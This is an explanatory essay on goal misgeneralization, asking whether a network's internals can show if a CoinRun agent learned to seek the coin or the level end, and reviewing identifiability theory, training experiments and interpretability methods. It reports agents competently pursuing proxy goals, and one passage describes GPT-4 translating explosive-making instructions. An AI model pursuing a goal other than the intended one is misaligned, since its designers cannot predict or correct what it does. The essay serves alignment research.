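# Can a network's internals show which of two perfectly correlated goals it learned?

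## What does the CoinRun agent show, and what is being asked?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error in some environment. It receives a number called the reward when it does what its designers want, and a training algorithm adjusts it so that rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. The reward defines success in the situations that come up during training, but it doesn't determine what the agent will do in other situations. Suppose a coin always lies at the end of a corridor during training, and the agent is rewarded for taking it. An agent that heads for the coin and one that heads for the end of the corridor will do equally well, so designers who had the coin in mind may not notice which one they have. The coin is the intended goal, and the end of the corridor is a proxy, a different feature that coincides with the intended goal in training.

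The standard example of two perfectly correlated goals comes from CoinRun, a small video game in which the coin is always at the end of the corridor during training. Researchers can find out which of the two an agent learned to pursue by separating them after training and watching where the agent goes, but it would be useful to know sooner. The agent is a neural network, and anyone who has a copy can read every number in it, so researchers may be able to find the answer while the coin and the end of the corridor still coincide.

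### An agent that runs past the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a side-scrolling platform game for measuring how well agents play levels they did not train on. The character starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are saws, chasms and enemies that pace back and forth, all of them deadly. A program generates each level from a random seed, so an agent trained on enough levels cannot succeed by memorising routes. The level ends when the character dies, takes the coin or runs out of time after 1,000 steps. Only the coin gives a reward, which is 10 points in the later experiments.

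At each step the agent sees only a 64-by-64-pixel image centred on the character, so the coin and the wall that closes off the level come into view only near the end. Agents become very good at the game. The stronger of the two networks that Cobbe and colleagues compared completed about 98% of unseen levels after training on an unlimited supply of levels. *Understanding RL Vision*, an article on the inner workings of a CoinRun network, examines an agent that failed about one level in 200.

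Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 ordinary levels, all with the coin in its usual place, and then put the coin in random but reachable spots. The agent still jumped and dodged competently, but it generally ignored the coin. Sometimes it ran into the coin on its way, but often it missed it and continued to the end of the level. Nothing happens at the end if the coin is somewhere else. In videos on the *Goal Misgeneralization* site, which accompanies a later replication, the agent reaches the end and the episode eventually times out with a reward of zero.

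The accidental collisions make the scores awkward to read. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested an agent with the same kind of training on 50,000 levels with the coin moved, and it took the coin in 59.13% of them. That sounds like an agent with some interest in coins. But a script that knew nothing about coins, and merely cycled at random between moving right, jumping right and stepping down to the right, took the coin 55.50% of the time. The remaining 3.63 points could easily come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive, and in one level the team watched it jump up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. (Armstrong and colleagues were promoting a commercial method of their own, which matters less for these figures, since they describe the ordinary agent. Their scoring differs from that of Koch and colleagues, so the two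 sets of results do not compare directly.)

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a cleaner control. They used a different training algorithm and a network with a memory, which the 2021 agent lacked, and they averaged over ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes for each. Their agent also ran to the end and typically ignored a coin in the middle of the level. When they made the coin invisible, the agent's rewards stayed nearly identical, which would be surprising if the agent steered by the sight of the coin. The average could hide a slight tendency to go towards the coin in some situations, but it is unlikely to hide a strong one. Both groups also found that agents trained with coins in varied positions did learn to go for the coin, so agents can learn that goal in this game.

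### What it means to pursue one feature or the other

Koch and colleagues first called this an objective robustness failure. Shah and colleagues proposed the name now commonly used, goal misgeneralization, for cases where an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. This can happen even when the reward is correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) illustrates this with CoinRun, where the agent received a reward if and only if it took the coin.

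Armstrong and colleagues write the definition out formally. Let R be the true reward and R′ some other reward, let E be the training environments and E′ the test environments, and let π be the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. Goal misgeneralization occurs if there is an R′ such that

- on E, π behaves approximately like a policy that maximises R′, and also like one that maximises R;
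- on E′, π still behaves like the policy that maximises R′, and no longer like the one that maximises R.

In CoinRun, R rewards taking the coin and R′ rewards reaching the right-hand end. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting, or at least need only a little tuning to do so, because otherwise the failure is one of ability.

The competence requirement excludes a more ordinary failure, in which the agent can no longer play. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues), the 2022 version of the first study, gives the example of an agent that fails because the contrast of its images was changed, and compares this with moving the coin. An agent's low score alone is therefore weak evidence that it learned the wrong goal, and experimenters have to rule out incompetence. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization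 via Minimax Regret* (2025) includes such a check on what it calls distinguishing levels, where the intended goal and the proxy call for different behaviour. It measures how well each agent does on the proxy goal, a measure that isn't used in training. Inputs of this kind are more generally called disambiguating examples.

Saying that an agent "pursues" the coin thus means that it would go to the coin even if the coin were not at the end of the level. This doesn't imply that the agent wants the coin or that the network contains a description of the goal. Koch and colleagues ascribe a goal wherever doing so helps to predict behaviour, and Shah and colleagues also don't require an internal representation. This definition is sensible, but it makes the goal harder to identify from the network's internals, because there may be no component that represents it. Researchers would then have to predict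 what the agent would do when the coin is elsewhere from whatever mechanisms produce that behaviour.

The agent may pursue the coin, the level end, both, or neither. If it pursues the coin, it should turn back for one it has passed. If it pursues both, it may, for instance, take a detour to a nearby coin and otherwise run right. Such mixtures do occur. In a maze game from the 2021 study, where only opening chests earned a reward, the agent went out of its way to gather keys it had no use for, but still opened chests some of the time.

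The CoinRun agent itself may be a case of that last possibility. For the 2022 version of their work, Koch and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. An agent whose goal was to be at the wall should have stopped there or come back. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. "Move right" therefore describes the agent better than "reach the wall" does, and "the end of the level" is shorthand for a family of proxies that only further tests can separate. The difference hardly matters for predicting what the agent does when the coin is moved, because agents with any of these proxy goals run past it. It would matter to a researcher who claimed to have found the goal "reach the wall" in the network's internals.

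### The question, and the tools for putting it to a network

Could anyone have told that the agent was pursuing the end of the level, given only the ordinary training levels and full access to the finished network? Full access means a researcher may inspect the network, run it on as many training levels as they like and calculate anything from the results. They may not look at how the agent behaves on levels where the coin is somewhere else.

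This restriction is artificial for CoinRun, where moving a coin is easy, but it stands in for cases where nobody knows which feature to move. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant that learned its job before the COVID-19 pandemic, when its user liked to meet friends in restaurants. "Book a restaurant" and "book what the user prefers" led to the same bookings throughout training, and the designers would have had to think of a pandemic to test for the difference. Many other conditions also stay fixed during any training run. CoinRun is useful because researchers already know the answer from the moved-coin test, so they can check whether a method's prediction is right.

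The ordinary agents in these studies all ran for the end of the level, so a method that answered "level end" for every network would be right about all of them. A convincing method would also have to recognise an agent that seeks the coin, preferably one trained on the same levels.

Each network receives the image as 12,288 numbers, one for each of three colours at each pixel. These pass through a series of layers, which produce a probability for each available action and a second output, the value, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed once training ends. Each layer uses its weights to compute new numbers for each image, called activations, which change from frame to frame. The network's internals are its weights and activations, as opposed to its outputs.

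Three basic tools recur in work on internals:

- A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a named feature, such as "there is a coin on the screen", from the activations.
- Attribution is a calculation of how much each part of the image, or each internal feature, contributed to an output. The simplest version works out how fast the output would change if a given pixel changed slightly.
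- Ablation removes a part of the computation, or fixes it at a constant, to see what changes. A researcher might set to zero the activations that respond to coins and check whether the agent still runs right.

Ablation comes close to what the question rules out. Removing the coin signal while the network processes a training image may put the network in a state that no training level ever produced, so one could object that the researcher has made a disambiguating example by other means. The same objection applies to painting the coin out of an image, which is roughly what Shah and colleagues did when they made it invisible. Still, much of the appeal of editing inside the network is that nobody has to build a new environment.

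### How closely the coin and the wall coincide

Whether these tools have anything to work with depends on what "always together" means, and the answer changes with the level of description.

Across training episodes, getting the coin is perfectly correlated with reaching the end of the level. The coin is always at the far right, so the agent gets it in exactly the episodes where it reaches the end.

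The match between the coin and the end wall is looser in individual frames. The coin typically stands just to the left of the wall, and the view scrolls with the character, so a few frames in each level should show the coin before the wall comes into sight. *Understanding RL Vision* also describes an enemy that briefly hid a saw, and an enemy could presumably hide a coin in the same way. The labels "coin on the screen" and "wall on the screen" therefore differ for at least some training images, even though no training level separates the coin from the wall.

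The coin and the wall occupy different pixels, so a network can respond to each separately. The network in *Understanding RL Vision* seems to have one internal feature for coins and others for left-facing walls. Not every pair of features can be separated by location. In another of the 2021 experiments, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow gem, then offered it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went for the star. The two candidate goals were a colour and a shape, which in training belonged to the same object and occupied the same pixels, so no crop or mask of the image would have isolated one from the other.

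Even in CoinRun, some versions of the two features stay tightly correlated where the pixels differ. As the character runs, its distances to the coin and to the wall shrink together, with a roughly constant gap between them. If a researcher finds a quantity in the activations that falls steadily as the character nears the end of the level, they can't tell from training levels alone which distance it measures. In frames that show a coin without a wall, both are still to the right, so the character moves the same way whichever one it pursues.

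## Why does behaviour in training leave the goal open?

Someone who watches a CoinRun agent play ordinary levels and wants to know its goal has to infer a reward function from behaviour. Langosco and colleagues write this inference down with Bayes' rule. Let τ be a trajectory, meaning the sequence of states and actions in one episode, and let R be a candidate reward function. Then

P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) × P(R)

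The last term, the prior, is how plausible R was before anyone saw the agent act. The term before it is the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce τ. One popular choice makes this probability proportional to exp(R(τ)), where R(τ) is the trajectory's total reward, so trajectories with higher reward are more likely.

Let R pay 10 points for taking the coin, and let R′ pay 10 points for reaching the spot at the end of the level where the coin always lies in training. On a training level, every trajectory earns the same under both. P(τ | R) and P(τ | R′) are therefore equal, and they cancel when we compare the two candidates:

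P(R | τ) / P(R′ | τ) = P(R) / P(R′)

Watching training episodes doesn't change the odds between the two goals, however many we watch. Anyone who favours one goal must be relying on the prior, or on evidence other than training behaviour.

For behaviour in training to leave the goal open, the two rewards must agree on everything the agent could have done on the training levels, not just on the states it visits. Suppose a third reward function gave 10 points for the coin and 1,000 for jumping into a saw. A competent agent never touches a saw, so this function agrees with the coin reward on everything the agent does. But the agent's avoidance of saws is good evidence against the third function, because the probability of a trajectory depends on the alternatives the agent passed up. The rewards for the coin and the level end meet the stricter condition.

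The training algorithm has no more information than the observer, since it receives only the reward numbers. If the designers had instead rewarded the agent for reaching the end of the level, every number would have been the same, and training with the same random seed would have produced the same network.

### The same problem in inverse reinforcement learning

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers rewards from behaviour, have long known that more than one reward can fit the same behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the causes. A constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, so it fits whatever the agent does. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant leaves the agent's incentives unchanged. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states give the same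 incentives as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh call these cases representational unidentifiability and consider them superficial, because the choice of units doesn't affect what an agent does in any environment. They use the term experimental unidentifiability for rewards that would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in the one where the agent was observed. The coin and the end of the level are an example of this, as Langosco and colleagues also point out.

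Watching the agent in more environments can resolve experimental unidentifiability, because each environment rules out the rewards under which the observed behaviour would have been a mistake. Amin and Singh prove that if the experimenter can choose any dynamics, and the agent acts optimally in each environment, a small number of environments is enough to recover the reward as fully as possible. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that a single environment can leave the reward ambiguous even with unlimited, idealised feedback, and its tests on 200 randomly sampled layouts confirm that the ambiguity depends on the layout.

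*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a theorem about agents that maximise reward while keeping their actions somewhat random. In a fixed environment, their behaviour determines the reward function up to exactly two kinds of change. The first is potential shaping, which adds bonuses for moving between states. These bonuses cancel out over an episode and leave the best behaviour unchanged. The second is any change to the reward for events that have probability zero. In ordinary CoinRun training, taking a coin in the middle of a level has probability zero, so the agent's behaviour is compatible with any reward for it.

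Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the inferred reward will be used. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call ambiguity tolerable if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. The ambiguity between the coin and the level end is tolerable for predicting how the agent will play more ordinary levels, but not for predicting what it will do when the coin has moved. Skalse and colleagues also point out that anything computed from an ambiguous object inherits its ambiguity. A more sophisticated statistic of training behaviour therefore can't distinguish two rewards that produce the same behaviour, because it will be the same for both.

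### Agents with the same training and different preferences

The argument so far shows that an observer can't tell which goal an agent has, but not whether the same training ever produces agents with different goals. The ordinary CoinRun agents all ran for the end of the level. If that always happened, a few tests would be enough to settle which goal every later agent has.

Testing an agent with the two goals separated doesn't always show which one it learned. In the 2022 version of their test of colour against shape, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in this test. The game shrinks each image from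 512 to 64 pixels a side before the agent receives it. In about half of the levels they sampled, this erased the line completely, so the agent often had no red line to choose. The gem vanished only about 20% of the time.

They built a simpler version with 5-by-5 mazes, no dead ends and objects redrawn in pure colours. This cut a training run from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to about 40 minutes, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes. In most set-ups they trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which determines the network's initial weights and its training mazes. Each agent then played 1,000 test levels for each pair of objects. An agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they counted 80% as a full preference.

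All the agents had learned, through the same training procedure, to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most strongly preferred the gem, as in the original study. When the line was green instead, many preferred the line and others the gem.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace much of this to how images are stored. An agent receives three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is high in both red and green. A network can therefore learn to find a yellow line using either the red or the green grid. If it relies on the green grid, a green line looks just like its training goal. In the red grid, the green line is hard to see, so the yellow gem is the nearest match. Nothing in training favours one grid over the other, so which one the network uses can depend on the random seed. An apparent preference for colour or shape may instead reflect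 which grid the network relies on.

To check this, the two researchers trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds, where a line is invisible in any grid that its colour doesn't use. When offered a red line and a green one, the agents split roughly evenly, and many showed no strong preference. An agent's choice between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line (an R² of 0.56), which is a fairly strong relationship but weaker than the researchers had expected.

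Some results don't fit the explanation. Agents trained to find a red line on black had only one grid to use, yet they split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers could not say why. Another 512 agents learned to find a white line, which shows in all three grids. Only one of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. The mazes were very simple, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek allow that agents in richer environments might learn something closer to real preferences for colour or shape. Even so, the results show that the reward and the training distribution do not always fix the goal, so tests on some agents may not predict what another agent trained the same way will pursue.

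### What a few disambiguating levels change

Varying the training levels can settle which goal an agent learns, unlike watching it play more of the same levels. Langosco and colleagues trained several CoinRun agents, each with a different share of levels with a randomly placed coin. With just 2% of such levels, the agents ran past a moved coin far less often, and larger shares reduced this further.

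For comparison, the experiment measured how often an agent would miss the coin if it treated the coin as invisible. Even the agents trained with every coin at the end of the level missed it somewhat less often than that, which hints that they were weakly drawn to it.

A little variety in training isn't always enough. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze where the cheese always lay in the top right corner, and the agent learned to go to the corner. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, agents kept using the corner as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

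*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* explains why training can fail to correct an agent that pursues a proxy when few levels distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. Ordinary training maximises the average reward over the training levels, but in practice it stops short of the maximum by a small amount, up to ε. If the total reward in each level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the two goals call for different behaviour in a share α of the levels, an agent that pursues the proxy everywhere falls at most α short of the maximum average reward. It therefore counts as successfully trained whenever α is no larger than ε. When the goals are perfectly correlated, α is zero, so even training that reaches the maximum doesn't rule this agent out.

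The proposed alternative is to minimise worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between what the agent earns on a level and the most that any agent could earn there. During training, a second program searches for levels where regret is large, and the agent trains on those. An agent that ignores the coin has its largest regret on levels where the coin is somewhere else, so these levels become common in training even if they were rare at first. The paper proves that an agent within ε of the best possible worst case will also be within ε of the best possible score on any mix of the available levels.

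The experiments used three grid worlds in which a mouse looks for cheese or opens chests. Under ordinary training, agents pursued the proxy unless disambiguating levels made up at least about 10% of training in two of the worlds, and about 1% in the third. The regret-based methods generally worked with smaller shares. In the world with cheese in the corner, for example, all of them succeeded at 1%. They still failed when the levels were rare enough, because the search can't repeat a level it has never found. They also depend on a good estimate of the highest possible score. In the world with keys and chests, the more flexible method did worse than ordinary training when it estimated this score from the best one seen so far.

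Minimising regret has the advantage that nobody needs to know the proxy in advance. But the program's search space must include levels that separate the coin from the level end, and the reward must be correct on those levels. One variant succeeded even when it started with no such levels, because its random edits to the mazes could create them. Where no available level separates the two features, minimising regret leaves the goal as open as maximising the average does.

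### Predicting the goal from the training history

Training behaviour that is equally likely under both goals leaves the prior unchanged in Bayes' rule, but that prior can be based on evidence. Networks of a given kind may learn some features more readily than others. A researcher who knew these tendencies could predict an agent's goal from how it was trained, without testing that agent on new levels. On this view, there may be no need to examine the network's internals.

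Brown and Young (2026) provide the best evidence for this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 298 agents in 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross, so "red" and "cross" were perfectly correlated during that training. Some agents had one stage of training. Others had a second stage with a different goal, and in some cases the maze also contained a distractor object that gave no reward. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

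They then tested every agent in 276 kinds of maze, one for each possible pair of 24 objects. Some of these objects had a colour or shape that had never been used for a goal. For each pair, they ran 100 episodes and recorded which object the agent reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps.

Training did not require the agents to choose consistently between unfamiliar objects, but they mostly did. Brown and Young gave each object one score per agent and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as σ(score of A − score of B), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, compared with 50% for guessing.

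Shape usually affected the scores more than colour did, and crosses had the largest effect. Features of the first-stage goal kept some of their value after the second stage. If the first-stage and second-stage goals shared a feature, its value grew, and the second-stage goal's other feature gained less than it would have otherwise.

To predict preferences from training, Brown and Young simulate the training in miniature, with a method they call latent policy gradients. They replace the network's 4.8 million parameters with a list w of ten numbers. An object with features φ (a list that marks its colour and shape) has the value

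v = φ · S w

where S is a table that sets how readily each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects another. The predicted probability of reaching an object is proportional to exp(v), with a weight of 1 for reaching neither. The simulation starts every entry of w at the same number and adjusts w by small steps to make reaching the training goal more likely, one stage after another. A further constant, τ (unrelated to the trajectory above), limits how single-minded the simulated agent becomes. With no distractor, each step is proportional to

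(1 − τv) σ(v) (1 − σ(v)) Sᵀφ

so w moves in only one direction, Sᵀφ, and stops when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. On the way, every object that resembles the goal, as S measures resemblance, also gains value.

Suppose that a single agent starts with w at zero and trains on a red cross until the simulation settles. Under the published values of S, a blue cross then has about 63% of the red cross's value, and a red ring has about 25%. The method therefore predicts that the agent learned "cross" more than "red", though the two always appeared together in training.

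Brown and Young score the predictions by their divergence from the observed choices, where zero is perfect and uniform guessing scores 0.368. The method scores 0.153 on training histories left out of the fitting. The best possible score for any model that adds up feature values is 0.125, reached by directly fitting a separate value for every feature to each agent. The method also carries over to more complicated training. When fitted only to agents trained in one stage, it scores 0.185 on agents trained in two, compared with 0.378 for guessing.

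These are good predictions, but they rely on more than the training history. Brown and Young fitted the 57 adjustable numbers that make up S, τ and the starting value to what agents did in the two-object mazes, which are disambiguating examples. The method lets a researcher skip testing the next agent, but only if somebody has already separated the relevant features and watched many similar agents choose. It would not have helped the first people to train a CoinRun agent, who had no such agents to learn from and no reason to list "coin" and "level end" as separate features.

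The random seed may also affect what an agent learns, since Ramanauskas and Şimşek found agents that preferred different objects despite having the same kind of training. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed, so they could not measure this directly. The small gap between 0.153 and 0.125 suggests that luck had only a modest effect on how much each feature mattered in their mazes. But they used only one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of task, so the tendencies they found may not hold elsewhere. Shape mattered more than colour for their agents, while the agents in the earlier maze study seemed to go by colour.

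### Intention and intervention

Behaviour in training also leaves the goal open for a conceptual reason. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition of intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if it would have no reason to prefer that action were the outcome guaranteed anyway. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she would stop if they were certain to grow without it. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would not light the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway, but he would still light it if the car were going to be destroyed regardless. He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

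Bob's case has the same structure as CoinRun. One action produces two outcomes together, so his behaviour on the day does not show which one he wanted. His goal would affect what he did if someone fixed one outcome and left the other alone.

Ward and colleagues make this precise with causal models, which are diagrams of how an agent's decision and chance events produce outcomes. Let M be the model of the ordinary environment, and let Γ(M) be the agent's policy there. Let M* be the same model, altered so that the outcome happens whatever the agent does. The agent intends the outcome, in their behavioural sense, if Γ(M*) differs from Γ(M). They also require that no smaller set of fixed outcomes would change the policy, which excludes side effects. Observing the agent on more ordinary CoinRun levels gives more detail about Γ(M) but doesn't show whether Γ(M*) differs from it.

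In the moved-coin tests, the ordinary agent kept to its policy, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. Agents trained with coins in varied places changed their policy, so they conclude that these agents did intend to get it. The ordinary agent's result shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason on its own. Ruling it out as one reason among several would require testing every combination of outcomes, which Ward and colleagues consider infeasible.

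Interventions can mislead too. When Ward and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, it complied. When they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. Taken literally, their definition of intention implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. They suggest that naming the explosive may instead have changed what the model took the text to be, or how it weighed helpfulness against harm. An intervention is informative only if it changes the outcome and leaves the agent's understanding and goals unchanged.

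Their paper also gives a subjective definition, based on the agent's own model of the world and the value it places on outcomes. The two definitions agree for an agent that acts optimally under every intervention and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so. The subjective definition can be applied without altering the environment, but only with access to the agent's beliefs and values, which are difficult to examine in real AI systems. Ward and colleagues therefore turned to behaviour.

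## Why might a network's internals say more than its behaviour?

An agent's weights determine what it will do with any image, including images from levels that nobody has built. If one agent would turn back for a moved coin and another of the same design would run past it, their weights must differ, even if the two agents played every training level identically. Weights can therefore contain evidence that is missing from an agent's behaviour in training.

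That argument is sound, but it is of little help by itself. The obvious way to get the answer from the weights is to run the agent on a level with the coin moved. A researcher who has only training levels must find the relevant difference some other way.

### Same outputs, different workings

Networks that produce the same outputs can look very different inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each receives the position of a pixel and outputs its colour. One network evolved on Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose which images to breed from. The other learned to copy the finished picture by gradient descent, the usual training method, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. Since the inputs are positions in a picture, the researchers could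 display each internal neuron's activity as a picture too. The two sets of pictures looked radically different. When the researchers varied the weights, the skull changed in far more meaningful ways in the evolved network.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, calculated how much evidence an internal recording can add. They built two small networks, one with loops and one that only passes information forward, whose outputs follow the same probabilities two updates after any input. No number of trials that record only this input and output can show which network is which. Recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials on average, even with a sensor that is wrong a tenth of the time. So few trials are enough because the researchers knew both networks in full and could calculate what each would do inside. Nobody has such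 complete descriptions of a CoinRun agent that seeks the coin and one that seeks the end of the level.

Ordinary training also produces this kind of variety. He and colleagues examined ten training runs of a small language model, Pythia-160m, that differed only in the random seed. In one task, the models read a sentence that mentioned two people and had to complete it with the right name. The researchers looked for the smallest set of attention heads (components that move information between words) that carried the answer. To test a set, they replaced its outputs with those from a different sentence and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. All ten models were 91% to 99% accurate. One head was enough in two models, but four models needed two heads and three models needed three. In the last model, the smallest set the search found had five heads.

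A network's internals can change while its behaviour stays about the same. In one run, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onwards, but the share of sentences for which the best single head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%.

None of this shows that the networks had learned different goals. The two skull networks agree at every pixel, so no input could make them behave differently. Models that use one head or three may likewise follow the same rule. To predict what an agent will do when the coin moves, a researcher needs to find an internal difference that affects behaviour once the two features are no longer perfectly correlated.

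### An example with two features

A very small network can show what such a difference looks like. Suppose its last layer receives two numbers from the layers before it. The first is 1 when the character is near the coin and 0 otherwise, and the second is 3 when the character is near the end of the level and 0 otherwise. In training the two always occur together, so the activations are either (0, 0) or (1, 3). The last layer has two weights, w₁ and w₂, which together are called the readout, and its output is

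w₁ × (first number) + w₂ × (second number)

Training calls for an output of 0 on (0, 0) and 1 on (1, 3). Any readout gives 0 on (0, 0), so the only requirement is that w₁ + 3w₂ = 1. Infinitely many readouts satisfy it, and three of them are enough to show the range:

| Readout | Both, (1, 3) | Coin alone, (1, 0) | Level end alone, (0, 3) | Starting weights that lead to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | (0.9, −0.3) |
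| (0, 1/3) | 1 | 0 | 1 | (−0.1, 1/30) |
| (0.1, 0.3) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | (0, 0) |

The first readout responds only to the coin and the second only to the level end. The third responds to both, but mostly to the level end.

Gradient descent does not favour any of the three readouts. If a is the pair of activations, w the readout and y the desired output, the squared error is (w·a − y)². Its gradient with respect to the weights is 2(w·a − y)a, which is always a multiple of a. The example (0, 0) therefore changes nothing, and (1, 3) can only move the weights along the direction (1, 3), so w₂ always changes by three times as much as w₁. This means 3w₁ − w₂ keeps its initial value throughout training. That value is 3 for the first readout, −1/3 for the second and 0 for the third.

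The starting weights thus determine which readout training produces. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) shows more generally that when gradient descent on a linear model reaches zero error, it arrives at the solution closest to where it started, whatever the step size. *Direction Matters* (2020) describes the same tendency in stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time.

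All three sets of starting weights in the table also give an output of 0 on (1, 3) before training. With the same step sizes, their outputs on the training examples match at every step. Even someone who recorded the network's behaviour throughout training couldn't tell which readout it had.

If the weights start at zero, the network relies mostly on the level end because the earlier layers happen to represent it with a larger number. An activation three times as large receives a weight three times as large, so it contributes nine times as much to the output. Small random starting weights give almost the same result. In real networks, training also changes the layers that produce the two numbers, so the rule about the closest solution may not hold.

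A researcher with access to the weights can tell the three readouts apart without testing them on examples outside the training data. The activations are the same in all three cases, but the weights differ. Multiplying each activation on the ordinary example (1, 3) by its weight, a simple form of attribution, gives contributions of 1 and 0 for the first readout, 0 and 1 for the second, and 0.1 and 0.9 for the third. Because the readout only adds these contributions together, they equal the outputs it would give for the coin alone and the level end alone. This may not hold in a network with nonlinear steps, where the effect of one feature can depend on whether the other is present.

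However, we know that the first number stands for the coin only because the description of the network included that label. On the training data, the first number is 1 when the coin and the level end are both near and 0 when neither is, so "level end" would fit it just as well. If we swap the two labels, the readout (1, 0) belongs to an agent that seeks the level end, though no weight or training activation has changed. The weights of the last layer show which number the network uses, but not how that number would change if the coin moved.

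To find out, a researcher has to go back through the earlier layers. In CoinRun, they might be able to trace the first number to the coin's pixels, but this wouldn't work for features that share the same pixels. A network may also blend the two features in both numbers. More generally, researchers may not always be able to tell mechanisms apart.

### Telling apart classifiers that agree

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, has defined a problem called "discriminating behaviourally identical classifiers", which isolates this difficulty. A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into categories. Two classifiers, C₁ and C₂, are behaviourally identical on a distribution if C₁(x) = C₂(x) for every input x drawn from it. In Marks's problem, one classifier reaches its answers in the intended way and the other doesn't, and they sometimes disagree on the full range of inputs for the task. The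 problem is to predict which will be more accurate on that full range, given their internals and labelled examples on which they agree.

In the hard version, researchers have no task inputs on which the classifiers disagree. In the relaxed version, they have such inputs but not the correct labels. The question about the CoinRun agent is close to the hard version, except that researchers have only one network to examine. Marks expects this to make the task harder because they have no good network to compare it with.

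The relaxed version would be trivial for CoinRun, because the designers know they wanted the agent to take the coin, and anyone with a moved-coin level could watch where it goes. It is a real problem only when people can't judge the right answer. Marks gives the example of two classifiers, one that labels statements by whether they are true and another by whether clever people would believe them. The two agree on easy statements. Difficult statements are simple to collect, but nobody can say for certain which are true.

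The boundary between the versions is somewhat blurred, because even the hard version permits unlabelled data from outside the task, such as the text on which a language model was first trained. That text may well contain cases where one feature appears without the other. Marks and colleagues used such text to help solve a small instance of the problem, in which a classifier relied on gender instead of profession.

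### Training classifiers to disagree

Two methods for the relaxed version of the problem train several classifiers that agree on the labelled data but differ on other inputs, then ask a person to choose between them. Neither method involves interpreting an existing network.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced a method called DivDis. It trains a network with a shared body and two or more output layers, called heads (unrelated to attention heads), each of which gives its own answer. All the heads learn to predict the training labels. On unlabelled images from the new setting, training also reduces the mutual information between the heads' answers, which is zero when one head's answer reveals nothing about another's. Rewarding disagreement alone wouldn't work, because one head could rely on the same feature as another and still give the opposite answer on the new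 images.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on photographs of birds. They removed every training example with a waterbird on land or a landbird on water, so the bird and the background were perfectly correlated. They then used 16 labelled images from the new setting to choose the better head, which was right 82.4% of the time on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Two networks trained separately, without training them to disagree, scored 34.8%. Choosing between those two with the same kind of labels raised this only to 36.0%, so most of the benefit came from training the heads to differ.

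In another test, each training image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph. Zeros always came with cars, and ones with trucks. Lee and colleagues took a training image on which both heads gave the same answer and applied Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions of an image that influence a network's output. It showed that one head was using the digit and the other the photograph. A person who wanted a vehicle classifier could therefore pick the right head from a single training image, with no new labels.

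This is a small success for attribution on training data, but the case was unusually easy. The digit and the photograph occupied separate parts of the image, and the heads had already been trained on unlabelled images in which the two features did not match. That training had made each head depend on one feature, whereas a network with ordinary training may use a mixture of the two.

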